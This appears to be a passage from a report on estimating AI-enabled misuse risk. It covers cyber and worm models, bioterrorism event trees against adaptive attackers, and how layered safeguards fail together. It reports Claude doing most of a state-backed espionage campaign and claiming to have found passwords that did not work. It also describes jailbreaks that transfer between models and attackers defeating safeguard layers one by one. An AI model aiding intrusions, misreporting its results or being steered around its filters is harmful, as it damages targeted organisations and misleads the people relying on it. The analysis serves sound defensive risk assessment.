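Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would slow such a unit down or mislead it. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For example, the expert above had a best guess of 130 actors and a mean of 170. A second estimator with the same best guess but a range of 110 to 150 would have a mean of 130, which is 24 per cent lower. If all four factors fell that much, the total would drop by about two-thirds.

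The first explanation is also doubtful, because a skilled unit can stop using a tool that hinders it. Access to a bad tool should leave the unit roughly as capable as before, unless it misjudges how good the tool is. The simulated experts themselves accepted that such a unit could limit the problem.

In November 2025, shortly before SaferAI published these models, Anthropic reported what it called the first known espionage campaign run largely by AI. A group that Anthropic believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few key decisions. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, so the simulated experts were right that AI causes some friction.

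This case shows that a state-backed group thought AI useful enough to use it for most of an operation, and that some of the break-ins succeeded. It can't be used to estimate a rate, because nobody outside the groups concerned knows how many others tried AI and abandoned it. Outsiders also don't know whether this group would have broken into the same organisations without AI. Unlike the attack in the scenario, this one had many targets and used mostly ordinary hacking tools. Outsiders know about it only because the group used a hosted model, whose developer could see what the group was doing.

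So the campaign is evidence against the idea that AI mostly hinders state hackers, but it doesn't show how much AI helps them. Together with the problem of the narrow ranges, it is a good reason to disregard the estimated fall in espionage risk, though not to assume a large rise instead.

A proper test of the models would need many cases over several years. Murray and colleagues outline one, suggesting that analysts should review a model if it predicts ten times the baseline damage but yearly figures show no effect. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase attacks is harder to test because hardly any figure could contradict it. Analysts would still have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes cybercrime, such as police operations and victims' willingness to pay.

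### Models that have outgrown the benchmarks

The late-2025 estimates assume an AI system that solves 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks and 12.5 per cent of the BountyBench tasks, the best results at the time. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved only 12.5 per cent of the Cybench tasks.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the Cybench tasks the company tested when given up to thirty tries at each. SaferAI's risk models are based on single tries, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a benchmark on which the best AI models score close to 100 per cent can no longer distinguish between them.

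*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides evidence on the kind of skill that BountyBench measures. It compares Anthropic's results for two of its models on the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, produced them 181 times. In another test, Mythos Preview wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the fix's release. These are Anthropic's own figures, and nobody has verified them independently.

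SaferAI's estimates for late 2025 are therefore out of date. The estimates for an AI system that solves every task may be closer to the present situation, but the human experts were least sure of those. The models also cannot estimate the added harm from more capable systems, because the estimated harm stops rising once an AI system solves every task.

One possible replacement is the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an AI system has to carry out a whole attack. Two OpenAI models took over a well-protected range in every completed run of AISI's tests. A range measures performance across the whole chain of steps whose probabilities the SaferAI formula multiplies together, and this multiplication can make progress look sudden. If an attack has ten steps and the system has a 0.8 chance of completing each, the attack succeeds 11 per cent of the time. Raising the chance at each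 step to 0.95 increases the success rate to 60 per cent. A benchmark that tests each skill separately would show only the modest rise from 0.8 to 0.95.

Even with better indicators, experts would still have to judge what the scores mean outside the laboratory. For example, AISI's range had no human defenders, so its results are an upper limit on what the same models would achieve against a similar network with an alert security team.

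### What the formula holds fixed

SaferAI's models also leave out improvements in defence, on the grounds that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be right for small firms in the first months after a release, but it is less plausible over several years, as software companies use AI to find flaws before they sell their products. The formula also limits attackers to one plan, although real attackers can switch when another pays better.

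The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, with no working safeguards. Murray and colleagues say that a further factor could represent the chance of getting such access. An analyst would need to apply this factor only to the extra harm from AI, because attackers stopped by a safeguard can still attack without AI. In the ransomware example, suppose safeguards prevent 60 per cent of the extra $78 million in harm. About $31 million of the extra harm remains, and the total falls from $118 million to $71 million. Multiplying the whole $118 million by 0.4 would give $47 million, which is too low because it also reduces the harm from attacks that need no AI.

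An expert can't express AI's effect on an entirely new attack as a multiple of the baseline, because nobody carries out that attack today and the baseline has zero actors and zero attempts. The expert has to choose absolute numbers with no history to rely on. Very rare attacks are nearly as difficult to estimate, and they include some of the costliest.

### GovAI's estimate for computer worms

Halstead and Righetti studied one such rare type of attack in depth, worms that destroy or lock data. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. The two best-known cases are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused roughly $1 billion in damage and NotPetya $10 billion, which may make them the costliest cyberattacks ever.

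Both worms used exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploits in April 2017, and the attacks followed within two months. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the hardest part of making such a worm is the "elite exploit", their term for an exploit that spreads without anyone clicking on anything, lets the attacker run code on distant machines with extensive privileges, and works on widely used software. If AI could write elite exploits, many more people could make worms.

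Anyone could have used the leaked exploits, yet the worst attacks still came from states, which might mean that few other people want to cause such damage. However, Halstead and Righetti point out that from 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. In their view, individuals stopped mainly because security improved, and AI could lead them to start again. This history supports the claim that individuals are willing to release worms, but it is weaker evidence that they are willing to wipe millions of disks.

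The 2017 attacks could have been much worse. WannaCry stopped damaging new machines if it found a live website at a certain nonsense address. Seven hours into the attack, a researcher registered the address for a small fee. Until then, the number of infected machines had doubled about every 1.2 hours, and eight more hours at that rate would have taken it from 230,000 to 24 million. Halstead and Righetti don't think growth would have continued at that rate, because victims would have disconnected their machines. They also note that damage rises more slowly than infections, since a company may have to shut down once a tenth of its computers are infected. After allowing for this, they estimate that the worst versions of both attacks would have caused around $100 billion in damage.

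To estimate the effect of AI, they asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to imagine a test showing that access to AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. In this scenario, the AI model was open-weight and had no safeguards. Between 17 and 21 people answered each round of the survey.

Halstead and Righetti used a risk model that, much like SaferAI's, multiplies the attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. It gives an extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. They also asked respondents to estimate the totals directly.

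| Direct estimate for 2026 | Group | Without further AI progress | With AI that can write elite exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | Experts | about 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

(The figures are medians, and the first two baseline percentages follow from the reported 3.5-fold and threefold increases.)

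The estimated increases are fairly consistent, at roughly three to five times, but the baseline estimates of damage are not. Two worms in 17 years caused $11 billion of damage between them, an average of less than $1 billion a year, but the median respondents expected $10 billion or more even without further progress in AI. Halstead and Righetti find the respondents' baselines implausible and give more weight to their other methods.

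Part of the gap probably comes from extreme outcomes. The median expert put the probability of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at 0.095 per cent. If $3 trillion is a typical value for that range, this adds nearly $3 billion a year to the expected damage. That is more than the baseline of $2.4 billion that Halstead and Righetti calculated from the experts' other answers, assuming that a major worm would do between $10 billion and $100 billion of damage. The result therefore depends heavily on where the range is cut off, and nobody can check a probability as small as 0.095 per cent against experience.

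Someone who estimates the total harm directly can account for things that a formula omits, such as how defenders would react. But the total doesn't show which part of the problem to work on, and two people may have quite different attacks in mind. Using the risk model reveals these differences. In GovAI's survey, the groups broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed substantially about who would cause it, especially about how willing states would be to attack and how much the middle tier of attackers could do. A government that expected lone hackers would spend its money on safeguards for widely available models, which would do little to stop a state.

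The survey also asked about two alternatives to an unrestricted open-weight release: hosting the model with safeguards, and giving selected defenders the unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The median response was that each would reduce the risk, but respondents differed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be long enough to find and fix so many flaws.

The shortest lag that AISI measured between closed and open-weight models was about four months. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that users of common software install 90 per cent of fixes within two weeks to three months of their release. With a four-month lag, that would leave software makers one to three and a half months to find the flaws and write the fixes.

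The imagined test result may also be closer than the respondents thought. Their median forecasts for when AI would achieve it ranged from 2029 to 2032, and all were made before Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now call those forecasts conservative. They know of no exploit by Mythos Preview that meets all their criteria at once, and Anthropic's expert staff had far larger computing budgets than a lone hacker would. But Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would reach the level they asked about.

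## When the attacker chooses: lessons from bioterrorism

In SaferAI's cyber models, attackers can't change their plans in response to the defences. In 2006 the US government applied an event tree to biological attacks, and bioterrorism analysts argued for years about the same problem. That analysis is the best-documented attempt to apply accident analysis to deliberate harm, and much of the argument applies to AI.

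### The 2006 assessment

A 2004 presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. The 2006 DHS assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk so that officials could find gaps in the country's defences and decide where to spend.

The event tree began with how often a terrorist group would start an attack, and its sixteenth stage covered whether the group would strike again. Experts supplied probabilities for the branches, including those representing the terrorists' own decisions. Other models estimated the casualties at the end of each path. DHS then expressed each biological agent's risk as a share of the total.

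DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The council's committee concluded in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults. The committee thought the main fault was that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as chance events, like storms or reactor failures. Terrorists watch the defences and look for a weakness, so the probability that they take a particular course "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

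The committee also complained that the model of how disease spreads needed data that did not exist, and that giving each agent's risk as a share of the total hid the size of the total. An official who learns that one agent accounts for a tenth of the total risk still doesn't know whether the total is worth worrying about.

### Two routes to the same harm

A small example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Terrorists can take route A, which succeeds with probability 0.3, or route B, which succeeds with probability 0.2. From past plots, analysts assume that 80 per cent of attempts use A:

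P(success) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28

The government can afford to cut A's probability to 0.1. If the 80/20 split stays the same, the total falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, a reduction of 57 per cent. But an attacker who always takes the better route switches from A to B, so his chance of success falls from 0.3 to 0.2, a reduction of only 33 per cent.

The fixed split can also make the wrong defence look best. Suppose the same money could instead bring both routes down to 0.15.

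| Defence | Route A | Route B | Risk with a fixed 80/20 split | Risk if the attacker takes the better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| All the money on A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Money spread over both | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Analysts who keep the split would put all the money on A. Against an attacker who adapts, they should spread it.

The event tree can handle this if the analysts ask their experts for a new split after each proposed defence. The experts might then answer that everyone will now use B, and the tree would give 0.2. The mistake is to judge new defences with a split that describes how attackers behaved under the old ones.

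### The department's reply

DHS (2008) responded at length to a draft of the committee's report. It denied having ignored the fact that terrorists are intelligent. It said the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before supplying the probabilities, so the probabilities already reflected those discussions. One member of the committee had argued at a meeting in 2007 that this was possible. DHS also pointed out that the committee's interim report, about a year earlier, had called the method "adequate but incomplete".

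It then criticized the alternative, a model in which the terrorist always picks the most damaging option, for assuming that he knows which option that is. Even the US government, after a decade of work on such predictions, could not always get them right. A realistic model would require knowing what terrorists believe an attack would achieve, and the intelligence services already had trouble tracking what terrorists do.

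DHS had also run a simpler analysis in parallel, which confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the ranking. This suggests the ranking did not depend much on the details of the tree. The comparison gives little information about how attackers would respond to a new vaccine or detector, which someone deciding on a defence needs to know.

Two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, polled leading experts for the department and found them divided. In 2010 they and three colleagues defended the approach in a journal article, using the formula

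risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

They saw "no fundamental difference" between estimating probabilities for terrorists and for natural or engineered systems, since every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows. Kaplan and Garrick's view of probability also permits such estimates. But an estimate of what a terrorist will do next year assumes the defences the analyst had in mind, so analysts have to revise it when those defences change.

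### Letting both sides choose

Greg Parnell, who chaired the committee, proposed keeping most of the department's tree and changing the branches where a terrorist makes a decision. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's report, describes his Bioterrorist Decision Model. Chance events keep their probabilities, as do the actions of the US government, which the terrorist can't foresee. At each of his own decisions, the terrorist takes the option with the greatest expected damage. The analyst works backwards from the end of the tree, because the value of an early choice depends on the choices that follow it. The calculation then produces the probability that the terrorist uses route B.

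Gerald Brown, another member of the committee, had developed a related model with two colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School. It gives the defender choices too, in three stages:

1. The defender picks a set of investments *d*, which are too large to hide.
2. The attacker sees them and picks the attack *a* that will do the most damage.
3. The defender limits the damage with a response *m*, using only what the earlier investments have put in place.

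With D for the expected damage and M for the damage that the response prevents, the defender solves

min over *d* of max over *a* of min over *m* of [D(*d*, *a*) − M(*d*, *a*, *m*)]

In the two-route example, the last column of the table gives the attacker's best reply to each of the government's options. The government should choose the row with the smallest number in that column, which means spreading the money.

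The third stage adds defences that limit the harm after an attack. Suppose a successful attack kills 1,000 people, and the government could spend the money on medical supplies that halve the deaths whichever route the attacker takes. Expected deaths would fall from 300 to 150. Protecting only A would leave 200, because the attacker can avoid that defence.

The committee accepted that this model is very conservative. DHS's objection is partly valid here, because an attacker who doesn't know the success rates may keep using A after the government has protected it, with only a 0.1 chance of success. Once A is protected, the attacker's chance of success is at most 0.2. A government that plans for 0.2 may overspend, but it will have accounted for the attacker changing routes.

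The committee also recommended red-teaming as a fairly cheap way to learn what officials have overlooked. It warned that each of its alternatives might be inadequate alone.

### Attackers who know more than the analyst

Brown and Cox went further than the committee in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), arguing that applying conventional probabilistic risk assessment to terrorism is "unjustified in general".

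Attackers can react to the risk analysis itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking might avoid the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, avoid the bottom two because they probably won't work, and choose the middle one. The ranking would then be wrong because the attacker learned of it. A less confident attacker might copy whatever the defenders think is most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would predict the attack correctly.

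Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, a million lives are at stake, and both sides believe that plan A has a 0.3 chance of success and plan B a 0.6 chance. A defender using conventional analysis would protect only against B, the plan more likely to succeed. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, he will use it in the 60 per cent of cases where it does and use A in the rest. Protecting against B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting lightly against both plans saves 576,000.

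With the same numbers, an attacker who has done no research tries B and succeeds with probability 0.6. If he can research both plans first, he attacks only when one of them will work. His chance of success rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, although neither plan has become any easier. Brown and Cox suggest that better information for attackers can reduce the threat, because they will drop plans that are bound to fail. In this example, it reduces the number of attempts but increases the number of successful attacks. An AI model that only helped attackers choose between plans would therefore add to the risk, and a test of how much easier it makes each plan would not detect this.

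Their most striking example concerns knowledge that the analyst doesn't have at all. The figures are hypothetical.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender doesn't know there are two groups and sees only the last row. A seems about four times as likely to succeed, so the defender strengthens the defences against it. In fact, B works about twice as well as A for both groups. A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. If the new defences push everyone towards B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

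Ezell replied in a letter that analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the proposed methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

Brown and Cox are right that the formula can rank defences in the wrong order, but their examples don't show how often it does so in practice. For evidence of that, they rely partly on Philip Tetlock's research, which they summarise as finding that experts' probability judgements about political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. Both sides were also defending their own work. Brown had helped to write the committee's report, and Ezell had polled the experts for the department.

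Brown and Cox recommend that defenders hedge by listing all the attack probabilities that fit what is known, then picking the defence whose worst result across the list is least bad. They also recommend moving money from guessing where attacks will come to making infrastructure recover quickly from any attack.

### From a biology test to a yearly risk

The GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites this dispute and uses a formula of the kind Brown and Cox reject. AI developers test whether their models can help with dangerous biology, and Righetti wanted to know how many deaths per year a bad test result would imply.

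He restricted the question to people acting alone or in groups of up to five, with no terrorist organisation or state directing them, who release a virus that causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. His model multiplies six inputs:

yearly deaths = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths per epidemic

The AI scenario assumes two test results. In a randomised trial, AI enables a further 10 per cent of science graduates to do the laboratory work for a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel judges that AI can help people write a satisfactory attack plan. The table gives Righetti's central estimates for biology PhDs, science graduates and everyone else, in that order.

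| Input | Without this AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Same |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 67% / 33% / 33% | Same |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | Same |
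| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | Same |

(The report's summary table labels the third row as the share "caught or stopped", but the main text treats it as a success rate.)

For science graduates without this AI, the first three rows give 20 million × 0.01 × 0.33 = 66,000 people who could carry out an attack. Multiplying this by 0.03 per million and by 0.2 gives about a 0.04 per cent chance of an epidemic each year. With the AI, the same calculation gives about 0.9 per cent.

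Adding the three groups gives about 0.17 per cent without AI and 1.4 per cent with it. Righetti's simulation, which uses a range for each input, gives 0.15 and 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 per cent intervals are very wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without AI and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with it. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave lower medians of 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it. The web page for GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives the reviewers' percentages as the headline result, with about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

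On the same inputs, most of the estimated increase comes from science graduates. PhDs account for about 70 per cent of the estimated risk without AI, but with it science graduates account for over 60 per cent, because there are so many more of them. An AI model that taught specialists a little more would add much less risk than one that brought graduates up to the specialists' level.

Intent is the weakest input. Righetti's evidence for it includes a database of past cases, with about two science graduates in thirty years who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one. He also looked at other kinds of violence for comparison and drew on a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, which *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) covers in more detail. Tetlock, whose earlier findings Brown and Cox used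 to argue against expert judgement, co-wrote the survey.

In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the intent of everyone without a PhD. If he had left it unchanged, the central estimates would give 0.8 per cent instead of 1.4. So the model includes some response by attackers to a new opportunity, but Righetti assumes the size of that response. A model like Parnell's would derive it by comparing the virus with the attacker's other options.

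Attackers do compare methods. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, failed several times to make biological agents and then made the nerve gas sarin instead. Righetti estimates that each doubling of the effort required would make about half the remaining attackers give up, plausibly because easier methods such as explosives exist. On this view, AI would have to make the work much faster to change most would-be attackers' choices.

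Righetti regards the estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI, since it leaves out larger groups and states. Its intervals are too wide to determine whether a developer should release a model. A developer can still use it to identify which disagreements matter, and a randomised trial can address at least one of them.

### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can measure the laboratory input more directly than the others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman, Righetti and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that together model the work of building a virus. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use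 the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

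The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures favoured AI somewhat. People who had it got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Completing more steps could matter to an attacker with no eight-week deadline. However, participants who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

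The trial gives no sign that the AI models of mid-2025 had reached Righetti's threshold, but its numbers can't be used directly in his formula. The tasks were separate and partly simplified, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials. That may be why 6.6 per cent succeeded without AI, whereas Righetti assumed 1 per cent for science graduates.

The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Participants began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also studies how much AI helps novices, in groups of 10 and 47 people. Its tasks are computer-based, so it can't show whether newer models have narrowed the gap between answering questions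 about laboratory work and doing it.

### What adaptive attackers change for AI

The largest correction would be to estimates of what a developer's own safeguards achieve. In the ransomware example, an attempt succeeded with probability 0.10 without AI and 0.165 with it. Suppose the help comes from a hosted model, and a weaker open-weight model would give a probability of 0.14. The hosted model's developer then adds safeguards that stop every attacker from using it. If the developer's analysts assume the attackers go back to working without AI, they will credit the safeguards with removing the whole rise of 0.065. But if the attackers switch to the open-weight model, the probability falls only to 0.14, and the safeguards have removed just 38 per cent of the rise.

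Some attackers won't switch, because they lack the skill to run an open-weight model or don't know that it would help. The two figures are the ends of a range, and a developer that reports only the higher one assumes that nobody switches.

Modelling how attackers adapt would also connect scenarios that SaferAI estimates separately. If small firms improve their defences against ransomware, some gangs will turn to invoice fraud or to larger victims. Analysts should therefore divide a common pool of attackers among the scenarios, assuming that attackers go where the expected gain is highest. This would require data on what attackers earn from each method, which is poorly recorded.

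They would also need to know what attackers believe, as DHS argued in 2008. The laboratory trial suggests that people's beliefs about how much AI helps can diverge from how much it actually helps. Between the second week and the eighth, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. If would-be attackers are like the participants without AI, a new model could lead to more attempts without making each one more likely to succeed, and a capability test would not detect the increase.

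Published test results might affect attackers' choices. A developer that reports which attacks its model helps with most could draw attackers to them, or it could prompt defenders to block those attacks first. Brown and Cox's examples show that either is possible, and a test score can't show which effect will be larger.

Much of the older method still applies when attackers choose their plans. The committee wanted decision models in addition to event trees, and Parnell's version reuses much of the department's work on the stages of an attack and its consequences. A randomised trial is still a good way to measure whether a given person with a given AI model can finish a laboratory task, because the result doesn't depend on which plan other attackers prefer. The chance that a hospital's backups work once an attacker is inside doesn't depend on that either.

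Analysts can calculate the value of each safeguard twice, once assuming attackers behave as they do now and once assuming every attacker takes the best remaining route. If the same safeguard is most valuable both times, the developer can adopt it without knowing how attackers choose. In the two-route example, the calculations give different answers, so the government would need better intelligence about how attackers choose or would have to hedge.

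## Layers of safeguards and how they fail together

Most developers use several safeguards at once, so that one can stop what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023), Ee, O'Brien and colleagues quote the US nuclear regulator, which wants plants to have "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense" so that they never rely on a single one. In a typical reactor, sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Emergency cooling takes over if normal cooling fails, and there are evacuation plans in case everything else fails. Plants also vary their equipment, because two identical pumps can break down from the same manufacturing fault.

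Security teams also layer their defenses. A hacker who steals an employee's password may still need a code from her phone. If he gets in, internal barriers keep him away from most machines, monitoring software may detect him, and backups limit the damage.

Ee and colleagues use an accident from January 1961 to illustrate the danger of counting layers. An American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. Of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the fall disengaged one and the aircraft's break-up made two more useless. Only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion. The accident was very nearly a complete common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several barriers at once.

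### The layers around a hosted model

| Layer | What it does | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The model itself declines dangerous requests | Remains in the copy, but users can remove it cheaply |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs, often smaller AI models, block some requests and answers | Users can leave them out |
| Account checks | The developer verifies customers and reserves the riskiest functions for a few | Gone, unless a hosting company makes its own |
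| Monitoring | Staff and software look for misuse across many requests | Gone, with the same exception |
| Bans | The developer closes accounts | Gone, with the same exception |
| Law enforcement | Police investigate and arrest people | Remains, but police can't ask the developer for logs |

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't patch a weakness in existing copies. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 mentions early evidence for a safeguard that might last longer, which is removing certain harmful sources from the training data. The model may then never learn the dangerous skill, while keeping its harmless ones. AISI considers it unclear how precise and effective this can be in practice.

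Anthropic's hosted model Fable 5, for example, combines several layers of safeguards. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained the model to decline dangerous requests, checks requests and answers during a conversation with small AI models called classifiers, and analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

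Monitoring depends on records, which some customers don't want a developer to keep. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises large customers a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but Anthropic will presumably have little to search if it later suspects one of these customers of misuse.

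### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Suppose a fraudster's request has to get past three layers: the model's training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers. Each layer fails one time in ten, a rate invented for this example. If the layers fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all three layers. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The remaining failures of each layer, with probability 0.09, are still independent, so:

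P(all three fail) ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107

That is about eleven times worse, and the shared cause accounts for 93 per cent of it. It also changes which improvements are worth making.

| Design | Probability that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three layers, a tenth of failures shared | 0.0107 |
| The same, with a fourth layer that has the same weakness | 0.0101 |
| The same three layers, with half the shared share | 0.0059 |
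| The same three layers, each failing half as often | 0.0051 |

Adding a fourth layer would cut the risk by 90 per cent if the layers failed independently, but here it cuts the risk by only 6 per cent because some failures have a common cause that affects every layer. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause reduces the risk nearly as much as making every layer twice as reliable.

Even safeguards that fail only once in 1,000 attempts offer little protection against someone who keeps trying. In 1,000 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. With the shared cause of failure, reaching the same probability takes 93 attempts.

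An opponent who can tell which layer stopped him, and can reuse whatever worked against the earlier ones, can beat the layers one at a time. Three layers that each fail once in ten tries would then take him about 30 attempts on average to beat, instead of 1,000. Once a method has worked, it will often work again until the developer fixes the weakness.

Bans and account checks limit the number of attempts. If the company closes each account after 20 attempts, the fraudster needs 50 accounts to make 1,000 attempts but only five to make 93. Needing 50 accounts might deter an amateur, but it would not deter the proxy network that Anthropic caught running more than 20,000 accounts.

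### Why layers have weaknesses in common

The model and both filters all miss the fraudster's letters because they check the same text, which looks harmless. A check for accounts that share a payment card uses different evidence, so it can work when all three have failed.

Layers can also share weaknesses because of how developers build them. A developer might make a filter from a smaller model in the same family as the one it guards, or train both on the same examples of dangerous requests. A kind of request missing from those examples could then get past both. Using a very different model as the filter reduces this risk but can create another, because the filter may be less capable than the model it guards. AISI warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its other defences have not improved as well.

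There is evidence that weaknesses carry over from one model to another. In a September 2026 episode of CyberScoop's podcast, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a guest discussed jailbreaks first found on small open-weight models that also worked on leading systems. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a publicly available jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek V4-Pro, and that attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area tested. Neither case shows directly that the layers around one model fail together. But many filters are AI models too, so some probably share weaknesses with the models they guard.

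A developer could measure how often safeguards fail together by running the same attacks against each layer. According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025), testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so testers can evaluate them separately and then combine the results. Multiplying the layers' miss rates assumes that they fail independently. Suppose testers run the same 10,000 attacks against each of three layers, and each layer misses 1,000. If the layers failed independently, all three would miss the same attack about 10 times. If all three miss 107 of the attacks, about a tenth of each layer's failures are shared.

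### Three frameworks from cybersecurity

Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy adapted three ways that security teams organise their defences, so that developers could check whether their layers left gaps. The table applies each to the fictional company with a hosted model.

| Framework | What it lists | A gap it might reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By function | Activities the organisation must carry out, such as governance and protection against insiders | Nobody has the job of passing payment details to the abuse team | Hard to tell which activities matter most and which threats they cover |
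| By life-cycle stage | Safety work at each stage, from design to use after release | The company tests before release but has no plan for jailbreaks that people report later | Can miss work that spans all the stages, and leaves out other organisations |
| By threat | Methods attackers use, drawn from real cases and research | Nothing stops a fraudster from paying people to open accounts | Covers only deliberate attacks |

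They recommend starting with functions, because the US standards agency NIST had already published a general framework of this kind for AI. That framework lacked detail. NIST's catalogue for ordinary computer security lists about 1,000 specific measures, and in 2023 AI had no equivalent.

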